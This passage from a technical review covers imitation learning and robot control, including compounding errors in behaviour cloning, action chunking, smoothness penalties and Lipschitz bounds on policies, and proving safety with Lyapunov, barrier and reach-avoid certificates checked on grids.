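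Near the rest point, a smooth policy is approximately linear. If it fits the demonstrations, it has the form u = ax − 0.6y, v = bx, with a and b undetermined. Under this policy the y terms in the first row of the table cancel, and each step multiplies x by 1.4 + a in system A and by a − 0.9 in system B. x shrinks only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4 in A, and between −0.1 and 1.9 in B, so no value of a works for both. The best compromise is a = −0.25, which makes x grow by 15 percent per step in either system, so an error of 0.001 reaches about 1 after 50 steps.

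A policy can destabilise a machine that is stable when left alone. In system A, x by itself would grow by a factor of 1.4 per step, but a positive x drives y negative, and a negative y pulls x back down. The expert's term −0.6y cancels this pull, and its term −1.4x keeps x from growing instead. An imitator learns from the data to cancel the pull, but not what to replace it with. Copying just 12 percent of the expert's response to y, and nothing else, is enough to make system A unstable.

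The linear pair alone does not prove the theorem, because a learner could copy a linear expert exactly on the data and never leave the line x = 0. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore add a second region of states, centred 3 units away along the x axis. There the expert's action depends on a complicated nonlinear function g and takes the machine exactly to the rest point. The learner can only estimate g to within about ε, so it misses the rest point by about ε in the x direction, which the demonstrations do not cover. Half of the demonstrations start in this region and half on the y axis. Those from the new region also contain no information about the response to x near the rest point, because the expert arrives there in one step and stays.

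Simply stochastic noise, meaning noise whose distribution does not depend on the state, does not help. If two runs of the same policy start slightly apart and receive the same noise, the noise cancels out of the difference between them. That difference grows as it would without noise, so the two runs cannot both stay near the expert's path.

### A bounded slope is not a correct slope

A limit on the policy's derivatives does not select the right value of a. The experts for A and B have Lipschitz constants of about 1.62 and 1.08, so any limit loose enough for expert A also allows the learner to use expert B's rule. In system A, that rule multiplies x by 2.3 at every step. The compromise with a = −0.25 and b = 0 is flatter than either expert, with a Lipschitz constant of 0.65, but it is unstable in both systems.

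Choosing the flattest function that fits does not work either. Among linear rules that match the demonstrations, the flattest has a = b = 0 and a Lipschitz constant of 0.6. In system A, this rule multiplies x by 1.4 per step, so an error of 0.001 grows past 1 after 21 steps. A gradient penalty pulls the learner towards this rule.

A much stricter limit would keep both systems stable by forcing the policy to do almost nothing, but then the policy could not reproduce the demonstrated response to y. The theorem has the ceiling 1/(ML²) because of this conflict. A learner can prevent the exponential growth by departing from the expert on the demonstrated states, but that departure causes an error of at least the order of 1/(ML²). Up to a constant factor, the ceiling is 1/8 when L = M = 2 and 1/1,000 when L = M = 10, so the theorem guarantees a larger error when the policy has to be smoother.

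This is consistent with the guarantee in *TaSIL*, which assumes the learner has the information missing here. The correct response to x is part of the expert's Jacobian at the rest point. A learner that could read this Jacobian, or ask the expert for its action at x = 0.01, would know which system it was in. For these two experts the gain G is 1.25, so *TaSIL*'s condition allows a slope error of 0.2, but without information about the correct response, any choice of a is wrong by at least 1.15 in one of the two systems.

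Giving the learner the dynamics would also be enough. A learner given the dynamics of system A could restrict its search to policies that stabilise A, although that search may take a lot of computation.

### Policies and data that escape the bound

The proof depends on all three restrictions on the policy: smoothness, no memory and simply stochastic noise. If any one is lifted, a learner can get around this particular construction. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-variable system whose next state is either 2x + u or −2x + u, where the learner doesn't know which. (They allow any factor above 1 in place of 2.) A rule of the form u = kx multiplies x by k + 2 or k − 2, and at least one of these has an absolute value of at least 2.

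A policy that tracks time could alternate between u = −2x and u = 2x. One of the two sends x to zero, so x reaches zero within two steps, after at most quadrupling. A policy with memory could also work out the sign from the first step it observes.

Another option is to toss a coin at every step to choose between the same two actions. The average action is then zero in every state, which is smooth, but the size of the noise depends on x, so the policy is not simply stochastic. Each step has an even chance of bringing x to zero. After ten steps, only one run in 1,024 is still away from zero, but in that run x is about a million times its original size. The policy looks acceptable on average if the cost is capped at 1, but it would be poor for safety on a real machine.

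The non-smooth policy divides the line into rings around zero, each reaching 16 times as far out as the one inside it, and switches sign from ring to ring. If the sign is wrong in one ring, then within two steps x grows into the next ring, where the sign is right, so x never exceeds 16 times its starting size. A Lipschitz constraint would forbid this policy because its action jumps at the edge of every ring.

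These escapes have limits. For a wider class of random policies with smooth averages, the execution error still either grows exponentially or improves more slowly with extra data than the training error does. If the machine is unstable without control, the execution error can grow like 2^H for any kind of policy, provided the system has enough state variables (43 for a task of 100 steps). In a talk on the result, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning (when the action space is continuous)*, Simchowitz and colleagues note that such unstable systems occur in aeronautics but are less of an issue in robotic manipulation.

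The remaining exception is when the states that the expert visits are spread smoothly in all directions. Ordinary behaviour cloning then has an execution error that grows only linearly with H, even on a machine that is unstable without control. This result also assumes smooth policies, an expert that stabilises the machine and a small enough training error. In the example of A and B, spread-out data would include states with x ≠ 0, where the two experts act differently.

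Simchowitz and colleagues tested several methods on the stable system from their proof. Behaviour cloning with an ordinary network produced large compounding errors. A diffusion policy did better, and executing its actions in blocks of four or eight improved it further, with no exponential growth in error. During a single training run of behaviour cloning, the error on held-out demonstrations fell while performance in operation got worse. Random actions, unrelated to the state, eventually did better than every learned policy, because their effects on the system fade. The system was designed to make smooth policies fail, so the experiment does not indicate how often real robots face this problem. It shows that neither a low test error nor a smooth network is evidence of stability.

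### Executing actions in blocks

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2026) proves that two common practices in robot learning avoid the exponential growth. In action chunking, one of these practices, the policy observes the state once, predicts a block of actions, and observes again only after the machine has carried them out.

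The guarantee for chunking requires the machine to be stable without control. It also assumes that the policy produces each block of actions by simulating itself on a model of the machine, and that the policy would stabilise this model, which does not have to resemble the real machine. If the blocks are long enough, the error along the whole path is at most a constant times the training error, however long the task lasts.

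Systems A and B show why a wrong model can be good enough. Suppose the learner is controlling system A but has settled on system B and its expert, and the state is (0.001, 0). It applies u = 0.0009, which would bring system B to rest after one step, so it plans no further input for the rest of the block. In system A, x jumps to 0.0023 and peaks at about 0.0031. But because the system is now running without input, x falls to 0.0004 by the end of a 20-step block. If the same policy chose a new input from the current state at every step, x would exceed 1 after nine steps. Blocks of fewer than 15 steps would still amplify the error in this example. In general, the required block length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants.

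Zhang and colleagues tested chunking on tool_hang, a difficult simulated manipulation task. They trained policies to predict up to 32 actions and varied how many the robot executed before the next observation. Executing slightly longer blocks drastically increased the success rate, while prediction length mattered much less. Success fell again with very long blocks, as expected, since a robot executing 32 actions at 20 per second goes about a second and a half without feedback.

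The robot in this task receives position commands, and a fast low-level controller tracks them, so the system that the policy controls is stable. HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot from the *TaSIL* experiments, has no such controller, and chunking performed very badly there.

### Adding noise to the expert's actions

For machines that are unstable without control, the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions in half of the demonstrations, but record the action the expert intended. Suppose the noise in system A or B pushes x from 0 to 0.1. The expert's next action includes a term of −0.14 in A or 0.09 in B, so one disturbed step is enough to tell the two systems apart.

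The learner's errors and the injected noise both enter the system through the actions, so they push the state in the same directions. The noise therefore provides the most information in the directions where errors would grow fastest. Zhang and colleagues prove that a policy with a small error on the mixed data approximately matches the expert's Jacobian in these directions. The method needs only one round of data collection, while DAgger and DART alternate between training and collecting more data.

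The resulting bound on the path error is proportional to the task length and the training error, and inversely proportional to the square of the noise level. It requires that the expert stabilises the machine and that the dynamics, the expert and the learned policy have bounded second derivatives. Smoothness helps here, as in *TaSIL*, because the learner can also infer the correct slopes from the data.

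The undisturbed half of the demonstrations also matters, because it rules out an error that the noisy half allows. In a system with many action components, a random noise vector is almost never close to zero, so a disturbed expert rarely visits its usual path. A smooth policy could therefore fit all the noisy demonstrations perfectly and still be wrong on that path by an amount proportional to the square of the noise level.

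On HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues compared noise levels from zero, which is plain behaviour cloning, up to a level that changed each of the six motor commands by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Enough noise improved performance significantly, matching DAgger and DART. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones ruined performance at the highest noise level. Once there were enough noisy demonstrations, the share of clean ones made little difference. Zhang and colleagues plot these gains as reward against the number of demonstrations. The "exponential improvements" in the title refer to the proven bounds, not to a measured ratio.

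Disturbing an expert with noise also carries risks, and Zhang and colleagues caution that equal noise in all directions may not suit highly dexterous robots. On Humanoid, a run ends when the simulated body falls over. They set the highest noise level there at the point where early falls had cut the recorded time steps to 80 percent of the maximum.

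## Smoothness penalties and Lipschitz bounds on robot policies

Many walking robots learn without an expert, through reinforcement learning. The policy controls a simulated robot, a reward scores the result, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Policies trained this way often switch rapidly between very different actions. Simulated motors usually deliver any torque instantly, so the reward does not fall when the policy commands full torque in one direction and then, a fraction of a second later, in the other. A real motor cannot follow such commands, so the robot vibrates, its parts wear out, and it may fall.

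Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, attribute noisy policy actions to exploration in reinforcement learning. Training adds random noise to the policy's actions, some of the noisy sequences happen to earn high rewards, and the policy learns to reproduce them.

A steep policy makes the oscillation worse. With a slope of 50, a sensor error of 0.01 can change the commanded joint angle by 0.5. The joint then moves, which changes the next reading, and the policy reacts again. Developers have no expert slopes to match here, so they try to make the policy flatter.

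### A gradient penalty for humanoid robots

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, start from a strict requirement: the policy's input gradient should stay below some K for every state and action. Nobody can compute the maximum over all states, so they replace it with an average over the states and actions that the current policy produces in simulation. They then replace the limit K with a penalty of fixed weight λ. Training maximises

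R(π) − λ · average of ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖²

where R(π) is the expected total reward and π(a|s) is the probability density of action a in state s. Despite the method's name, this is a gradient penalty, and it sets no limit on the slope at any state.

For a policy that adds Gaussian noise of size σ to a mean action μ(s), the gradient inside the penalty is

J_μ(s)ᵀ(a − μ(s)) / σ²

Each sampled action therefore tests the Jacobian along one random direction, much like the random vectors in policy distillation. Averaged over the noise, the penalty equals ‖J_μ(s)‖²/σ², where ‖J_μ(s)‖² is the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries. If training also adjusts σ, the policy can lower the penalty by becoming noisier, without changing its mean action.

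The two usual remedies are smoothness rewards and low-pass filters. Smoothness rewards subtract points for fast joint movements, high accelerations or energy use. The simulator computes these penalties, so training has to find by trial and error which policy changes reduce them, whereas it can differentiate the gradient penalty directly. A low-pass filter blends each new action with earlier ones and sends the result to the motors. Chen and colleagues note that this damps exploration. Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024) add in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* that the policy's own outputs can oscillate even more when they are filtered. Because the filter's output depends on past actions, a policy that does not observe them cannot predict what a new action will do.

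Chen and colleagues compared these methods on a simulated humanoid that had to walk at a commanded speed. They trained three policies for each setting and ran each one on 1,000 simulated robots for ten seconds. Action jitter in the table is the third derivative of the actions with respect to time. A higher task return means the robot followed its commands more closely.

| Method | Action jitter | Energy | Task return |
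|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 42.19 | 42.7 | 28.9 |
| Low-pass filter | 7.86 | 32.8 | 25.0 |
| Smoothness rewards | 5.74 | 25.9 | 26.6 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.001 | 3.69 | 27.1 | 26.3 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.002 | 3.21 | 24.6 | 26.0 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.005 | 2.10 | 26.2 | 23.9 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.17 | 5.9 | 16.1 |

With λ = 0.002, the gradient penalty removed 92 percent of the jitter and reduced the return by about 10 percent. Smoothness rewards gave nearly the same return and energy use, and the difference in return is within the spread between training runs. The penalty's practical advantage is that it has one weight to tune instead of several.

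Setting the weight λ to 0.01 removes almost all the jitter, but it also cuts the average joint speed to about a quarter of its value at 0.002, so the robot hardly moves. Average jitter is a poor guide to the risk of setting the weight too low. At λ = 0.001 it is only 15 percent higher than at 0.002, yet Chen and colleagues warn that such policies can develop jittery behaviour that is dangerous on a real robot.

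The penalty also has to cover every input the policy can react to. The policy receives its current observation and a history of earlier ones. When Chen and colleagues penalised only the gradient with respect to the current observation, jitter rose from 3.21 to 7.16, because the policy could still respond sharply to changes in the history.

### Tests on real robots

Chen and colleagues then ran policies with λ = 0.002 on the Fourier GR1T1 and GR1T2, the Unitree H1 and the Berkeley Humanoid. All four robots walked without further training. Each robot's jitter differed by less than 10 percent between smooth, soft and rough ground, measured in ten-second runs of three policies per robot. The tests included no other smoothing method, so they show that the penalised policies work on hardware but not that the penalty was necessary.

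Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) later made part of the missing comparison in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, which tested several policies on TOCABI, a humanoid robot 1.8 metres tall that weighs 100 kilograms. Without any smoothing, the robot vibrated and failed to walk in all three tests. With smoothness rewards it walked but still oscillated slightly, and with the gradient penalty it walked without visible vibration. The researchers also report that simulation measurements did not always show whether a policy would vibrate on the real robot, so they still had to test it there.

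These tests involve only walking. On faster movements, Xie and colleagues found the gradient penalty much less effective. They measured how much of the energy in a policy's actions lies above 10 Hz, roughly the limit of human control. For a simulated backflip, the share was 27 percent without smoothing and 34 percent with the gradient penalty. Penalizing the full Jacobian, instead of one random direction per sample, reduced the share to 4 percent.

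However, this comparison is probably unfair to the gradient penalty. Xie and colleagues gave both penalties a weight of 10. As they write them, their own penalty is ‖J‖² and the gradient penalty is ‖Jᵀ(a − μ)‖², without the division by σ². Their noise has a variance of 0.01, so the gradient penalty averages only a hundredth of theirs. The result is therefore little evidence of how a gradient penalty with a well-chosen weight would perform.

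Using the full Jacobian also slows training. With an ordinary network, each iteration took about 1.5 times as long, and training needed almost twice as many iterations. A small Jacobian doesn't guarantee that actions change slowly over time, either. During a backflip the state changes fast, so even a fairly flat policy has to change its actions quickly.

### Comparing actions at nearby states

A penalty can also compare the policy's actions at two nearby inputs, which avoids computing a gradient with respect to the input. L2C2, short for locally Lipschitz continuous constraint, picks a random state near the current one and penalises the difference between the policy's actions in the two states. The distance to the next state limits how far away the random state can be, so the neighbourhood grows when the robot moves fast. L2C2 applies the same penalty to the value network, which predicts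 future reward during training.

Christmann and colleagues compared L2C2 with six other methods on eight tasks. They measured smoothness by averaging the frequencies in the actions, weighted by strength, so a lower score means smoother actions. On a task where a four-legged robot imitates a recorded gait, L2C2 lowered the score from 0.68 to 0.52 and left the reward unchanged. On a task where a simulated hand turns a cube, it lowered the score from 1.82 to 1.64 with no loss of reward.

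A smoothness score means little by itself. On the same hand, one method that limits only the last layer of the network lowered the score to 0.09, but only because the policy had not learned the task, and the reward fell from 5,025 to 166.

Christmann and colleagues recommend L2C2, either alone or combined with LipsNet, a network that divides its output by the size of its own Jacobian and multiplies it by a learned limit. They report that the combination improves smoothness by 26.8 percent and reduces reward by at most 2.8 percent. These figures exclude two tasks whose results varied widely. On one of them, landing a simulated spacecraft, the average reward dropped from 170 to −281.

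On a real four-legged robot, L2C2 and the combination gave the best results. Randomising masses, friction and sensor noise during training accounted for part of the improvement, since it already made an ordinary policy much smoother. With this randomisation, several smoothing methods did worse than the ordinary policy on two of the three tasks. The combination did have an advantage outside normal operation. When somebody lifted the robot or turned it over, ordinary policies tended to produce sudden bursts of oscillation, while the combined policy stopped moving until the robot was upright on the ground again.

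L2C2 may sample random states that the robot could never reach. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, use only states that occurred. They call two states similar if both could have followed from the same previous state, for example because of a random disturbance. A second output of the network predicts the policy's next action from the previous state, and the penalty pulls the actual action towards this prediction. The less random the transitions are, the less this restricts the policy, because when the previous state determines the next one, an accurate predictor can match even a very steep policy.

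The method, ASAP, also penalises a(t+1) − 2a(t) + a(t−1), the change in the rate at which actions change, scaled by the size of the movement. This term is zero when an action rises steadily and large when it alternates up and down. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ASAP lowered the smoothness score from 1.71 to 0.18, while the reward fell from 2,902 to 2,691. L2C2 lowered the score only to 1.34. Most of ASAP's improvement came from the penalty on actions over time, which an earlier method had introduced and which brought the score to 0.24 on its own.

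With ASAP, a simulated robot arm also reached its target more accurately, and its average error fell from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. But on a task where the arm lifts a cube, the spread of rewards roughly doubled. Kwak and Hwang suspect that suppressing oscillation also restricted exploration in some training runs. They did not test ASAP on a physical robot.

A flatter policy reacts less to sensor noise, but also less to real changes. In *LipsNet++*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore treat noisy observations and steep policies as separate causes of fluctuating actions. A trainable filter in the first part of their network keeps the useful frequencies in the observations and suppresses those dominated by noise. The second part maps the filtered observations to actions, with a penalty on its Jacobian. This lets the policy respond strongly to a slow tilt and weakly to a fast flicker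 of the same size, which a limit on slope alone cannot do. Song and colleagues claim the best noise robustness and action smoothness so far, based on simulations and tests that include a small driving robot.

### Why a penalty is not a bound

A penalty can be zero at every point where training evaluates it even if the function is very steep elsewhere. For example, if a network turns one shape into another as time runs from 0 to 1, and training penalises its slope only at times 1/3 and 2/3, the shape may change smoothly at those times but unevenly at others.

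A function of one variable shows how this happens. Let f(t) rise from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1. The flattest choice is f(t) = t, with a slope of 1 throughout. But

f(t) = t − sin(6πt)/(6π)

has a slope of exactly 0 at 1/3 and 2/3, so it scores better on the penalty. Its slope at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 is 2. A function that stays flat except for a jump of width 0.001 near t = 1/2 would also have no penalty, and its slope would reach at least 1,000.

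Evaluating the penalty at more points would solve the problem in one dimension, but a humanoid's policy has dozens of inputs, and training evaluates the penalty only at states that the simulated robot visits. A stumble that never occurs in simulation contributes nothing to the average. Even among visited states, a few where the policy is steep can have little effect on the average if the policy is flat at most of the others.

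Xie and colleagues avoided this limitation with a policy whose action is K·s plus terms that do not depend on the robot's state s. A network computes the matrix K from the reference motion that the robot should imitate at that moment. The Jacobian is K for every state, so a penalty evaluated at one state applies equally to all others. During walking, less than 1 percent of the energy in this policy's actions was above 10 Hz, compared with 9 percent for an ordinary network without smoothing. A policy of this kind also made Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, hop while swinging the arm, but it can only follow a given reference motion.

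Liu, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization*, propose a bound that works for more general networks. They developed it for networks that represent shapes, so that such a network can interpolate smoothly between them. As Christmann and colleagues describe it, each layer i has its own trainable number cᵢ, and the network rescales that layer's weights so that it stretches distances by at most softplus(cᵢ). The softplus function, log(1 + eᶜ), keeps this limit positive. Training adds to the loss

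λ × softplus(c₁) × softplus(c₂) × … × softplus(c_N)

The product is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant for every input, including those far from the training points. Training lowers this bound as far as the task and the weight λ allow, so the designer doesn't have to choose it in advance. De Oliveira and colleagues used a similar trained bound for the system with three variables.

This bound made robots' actions smoother but reduced their reward. When Christmann and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to follow a commanded velocity, the smoothness score, where lower is smoother, fell from 0.40 to 0.24, and the reward fell from 5.98 to 5.34. For the hand that turns a cube, the reward fell by three quarters.

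Spectral normalisation sets the network's Lipschitz limit before training. It divides each layer's matrix by its spectral norm and multiplies the last layer by the chosen limit. Shin and colleagues used a limit of 0.2 on TOCABI. In simulation, the change in torque between time steps fell from 27.4 without smoothing to 9.3, about the same as with the gradient penalty. Training needed 12 GB of graphics memory instead of 19. A limit of 1.0 allowed noticeable jitter, and with 0.1 the policy failed to learn.

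On the real TOCABI, spectral normalisation also prevented visible vibration, but the robot followed its commands less accurately, with a squared velocity error 1.5 to 2.5 times as large as with the gradient penalty. The limit is also slightly approximate, because training uses a fast estimate of each spectral norm that can be a little too low. A safety argument would need an exact calculation for the finished network.

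### Noise, delays and attacks

A valid Lipschitz bound limits how much a sensor error of a given size can change the action. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, tested whether this helps on two tasks. The first was to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there with a torque between −1 and 1. Their network had a Lipschitz bound of 4, so an error of 0.11 in the measured state could change the torque by at most 0.44.

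In normal operation, the bounded policy scored −157 and the ordinary policy −153, where higher is better. With a deliberately chosen error of 0.11 in the measurements, or a delay of 0.1 seconds, only the bounded policy could still hold the pendulum upright. A limit of 3 was too strict and worsened performance.

The second task was the Atari game Pong, which the policy plays from screen images. The highest possible score is 21. Barbara and colleagues searched for small changes to the image that would alter the policy's output as much as possible, then made those changes larger until the policy lost. They compared spectral normalisation with Sandwich layers, which also guarantee a limit but allow a wider range of functions. The table lists the limit, the steepest slope found by searching, the normal score and the smallest change that made the policy lose.

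| Network | Limit | Slope found | Score | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | 6.1 | −18.7 | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 60 | 24.7 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.2 | 17.5 | 183 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.9 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

The best Sandwich network withstood changes more than ten times as large as the ordinary network did, with almost the same score. But robustness depends on how the network is built as well as on the limit on its slope. With a limit of 60, spectral normalisation gave a policy thirty times less steep than the ordinary one, yet it was defeated by changes half as large, because it barely won even without interference. At a limit of 100, the Sandwich and spectrally normalised networks had almost the same slope,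 but the Sandwich network withstood changes twice as large.

Neither result proves safety. The bound limits how strongly the policy reacts to an error, but the effect on the pendulum or the game depends on everything that happens afterwards. Simchowitz and colleagues use linear systems to show that a policy with a low Lipschitz constant can still destabilise a machine.

### When the safe action has to jump

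All these methods assume that similar inputs should produce similar actions. The assumption fails when two different actions are safe but their average is not. Suppose a robot is heading towards a post and can pass on either side. Its policy outputs a steering value u, negative for left and positive for right, and the robot is safe only if |u| is at least 0.5.

A continuous policy that steers left around a post for some inputs and right for others must also output every steering command u in between. For at least one input, u is zero and the robot drives straight at the post. With a Lipschitz constant of 5, u can only change from −0.5 to 0.5 over an input distance of at least 1/5 = 0.2, and the steering is too weak throughout this band. With a constant of 1, the band is at least 1.0 wide. A constant of 500 allows a band as narrow as 0.002, but no continuous policy can eliminate it.

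Training error may not reveal the problem. If an expert jumps from −0.5 to 0.5, a continuous policy can copy it with a tiny average error by moving between the two values within a narrow band. But its error in the sup norm is at least 0.5, because the policy's value at the jump cannot be less than 0.5 away from both of the expert's values.

Feedback helps, since a robot that starts to drift left can steer further left, but it cannot remove the danger. Suppose the post is 1 metre wide and one second ahead, u is the robot's sideways speed in metres per second, and the policy's slope with respect to sideways position is at most 5. The distance between two robots that start side by side can grow by a factor of at most e⁵, or about 148, before they reach the post. If some starting positions lead past the left edge and others past the right, one leads exactly to each edge. These two positions are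 at least 1/148 of a metre apart, or about 7 millimetres, and every robot that starts between them hits the post. If the slope is at most 1, they are at least 37 centimetres apart.

A policy that always passes on the left would avoid the problem if there is room. Smoothness is unsafe only if the task requires both choices.

Optimal controls can jump for other reasons too. The fastest way to bring a cart to rest in front of a wall is to accelerate and then brake, both at full force, which control theorists call bang-bang control. If the force ranges from −1 to 1 and the policy's Lipschitz constant is 5, the switch from full acceleration to full braking must span a distance of at least 0.4 in the cart's state space. The policy can start this transition early enough that the cart is braking fully by the time it must. The cart then arrives later but does not hit the wall, whereas no placement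 of the transition helps the robot that must pass the post on both sides.

According to Barbara and colleagues, the pendulum's optimal policy has similarly sharp boundaries, where the torque switches direction. They suggest this is why a limit of 3 was too strict. The ordinary network learned these boundaries and did slightly better in normal operation, but a small delay or measurement error near a boundary could reverse its torque. A robot in front of the post has the same problem if its policy jumps between left and right, because noisy readings could make it alternate between the two and end up going straight.

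The robot therefore has to commit to a side, which requires memory. A smooth network can score both sides, and a fixed rule can select the side with the higher score and keep it until the other side leads by at least 0.5. If the difference between the scores has a Lipschitz constant of 5, the input has to change by at least 0.1 before the choice can change. The smooth scores protect the choice from small errors, but the steering can still jump.

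## Proving safety between grid points with Lipschitz constants

Engineers use a certificate function to prove that a machine stays safe, because a limit on the policy's slope does not prove this. The function assigns a number to every state and must satisfy a condition on each step. If the condition holds in every state, it rules out failure over runs of any length. A computer can check only finitely many states, so the proof needs Lipschitz constants to cover the rest.

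### Certificate functions

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a rest point. It is zero at the rest point, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step of every trajectory. For the expert that halves its distance x from the target at every step, V(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov function, because it falls by 0.5|x| each time.

A barrier function B separates safe from unsafe states. It is at most 0 at every starting state and above 0 at every unsafe state. If no step leads from a state with B ≤ 0 to a state with B > 0, then no run reaches an unsafe state. This doesn't prove that the machine will reach its goal, since a car that stays parked can also meet these conditions.

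If the dynamics are random, a gust of wind can push the machine the wrong way, so no certificate falls at every single step. Engineers then require it to fall on average. A random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value is a supermartingale. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) proposes a version for machines that should reach a target, with probability at least ρ, without entering an unsafe state first. The certificate V is never negative and meets three conditions:

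- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state.
- Wherever V is below 1/(1 − ρ) and the machine has not reached the target, the expected value of V after the next step is lower than V by at least some fixed amount δ.

For ρ = 0.99, V starts at 1 or less and is at least 100 at any unsafe state. Suppose a run ends when it reaches the target or when V reaches 100. Since V falls on average, its expected value at the end is at most 1. If more than 1 percent of runs ended with V at 100 or above, those runs alone would raise the average above 1, so at least 99 percent of runs reach the target first. Runs cannot continue forever, because V falls by at least δ per step on average and cannot go below zero. With δ = 0.001, a run takes at most 1,000 steps on average.

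### From a grid point to its surroundings

Let f(x, u) be the next state after action u in state x, and let π be the policy. The argument uses three Lipschitz constants. L_V limits how fast the certificate changes with the state, L_f limits how fast the next state changes with the current state and action, and L_π limits how fast the action changes with the state. Distances are sums of the absolute differences in each coordinate.

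Suppose every state x lies within τ of some grid point p. Moving from p to x has the following effects:

- The action changes by at most L_π τ.
- The state and action together change by at most (1 + L_π)τ.
- The next state changes by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ.
- The certificate at the next state changes by at most L_V L_f(1 + L_π)τ.
- The certificate at the current state changes by at most L_V τ.

The decrease over one step is the certificate's current value minus its next value. Between p and x, it can therefore change by at most

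τ · L_V(L_f(1 + L_π) + 1)

If the certificate falls by more than this margin at every grid point, it falls at every state. With random dynamics, the same argument holds for each noise value and therefore for the average.

If L_V = 2, L_f = 1.2, L_π = 3 and τ = 0.001, the required margin is L_V(1 + L_f(1 + L_π))τ = 2 × 5.8 × 0.001 = 0.0116. On a square with sides of length 2, this grid has 4 million points, and a four-dimensional cube with the same side length would need about 2.6 × 10¹⁴.

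A flatter policy reduces the computation needed for the proof. Lowering L_π from 3 to 0.5 reduces the margin to 0.0056, so a grid about twice as coarse is enough. For this reason, Žikelić and colleagues penalise Lipschitz bounds above a threshold for both the policy and the certificate during training, and report that the coarser grid speeds up verification significantly.

The check never accepts an invalid certificate, but it can reject a valid one. If V falls by 0.01 at every state, the certificate is valid but fails the check above because 0.01 is less than 0.0116. With τ = 0.0008, the required margin is 0.0093 and the same certificate passes. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) describes the same limitation for contraction metrics, which certify that any two trajectories move closer together. Its grid check requires a margin of the Lipschitz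 constant times τ, and when a candidate fails, the check returns the grid points where it failed.

A Lyapunov function always fails the check close to the rest point. V cannot decrease by more than its own value, so a grid point where V is below 0.0116 can't pass. The proof therefore covers only the approach to a small neighbourhood of the rest point, and this neighbourhood shrinks as the grid gets finer. The reach-avoid certificate doesn't have this problem because it doesn't have to decrease inside the target.

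### Uncertain dynamics and recorded demonstrations

Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, applied this margin to machines whose dynamics are only partly known. They modelled the unknown part with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a range of error with each prediction. The Lyapunov function must fall by the margin even for the worst next state within that range. Within the region where this condition holds, the policy can collect more data without losing stability. New data narrow the error range, and the region grows. The guarantee holds with high probability, provided the true dynamics are as regular as the statistical model assumes.

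*Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) uses recorded states instead of a regular grid. Training pushes the barrier function to one side of zero at states the expert visited and to the other side at sampled states around them, with a margin on each side. If the samples are dense enough for the function's Lipschitz constants, the conditions also hold between them. The proof doesn't cover regions the demonstrations miss, so demonstrations along one narrow path support a safety claim only near that path.

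### Training a certificate until it passes

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) combined the reach-avoid certificate with an automatic loop. Ordinary reinforcement learning supplies the initial policy. A learner then trains a second network as the certificate, and a verifier checks it on a grid. The verifier returns any states that break the conditions as counterexamples. The learner trains on these and on fresh random states, and the loop repeats until the certificate passes.

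The learner adjusts the policy as well as the certificate, so the final proof applies to the adjusted policy, not to the original network.

The verifier uses a slightly smaller margin than the one derived above because Badings and colleagues replace the term L_V τ, which covers the change in V between the grid point and its neighbours, with a direct lower bound on V over the whole cell. They obtain this bound by passing the cell's range of inputs through the network layer by layer. The remaining margin, τK with K = L_V L_f(1 + L_π), is 0.0096 in the worked example. To bound the expected next value, the verifier divides the possible noise values into cells, takes an upper bound on V in each, and weights each bound by its cell's probability.

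When a grid point fails, the verifier first checks whether a finer grid could help. If the conditions fail at the point itself, the certificate is wrong and a finer grid won't fix it. If the conditions hold there but without the required margin, the verifier splits only that cell, and the size of the shortfall determines how finely. For example, if K = 20 and the certificate falls by 0.01 at the point, τ has to be below 0.0005.

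### Lowering the Lipschitz constants

High probabilities make the reach-avoid certificate very steep. For ρ = 0.999999, V must rise from at most 1 at the starting states to at least a million at the unsafe ones. In one benchmark, a linear system with two state variables, these sets are 1.15 apart, so L_V is at least about 870,000.

Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. The logarithm only has to climb from 0 to 13.8, which over the same distance requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 12. The condition on each step becomes

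log E[exp V(next state)] < V(cell) − τK

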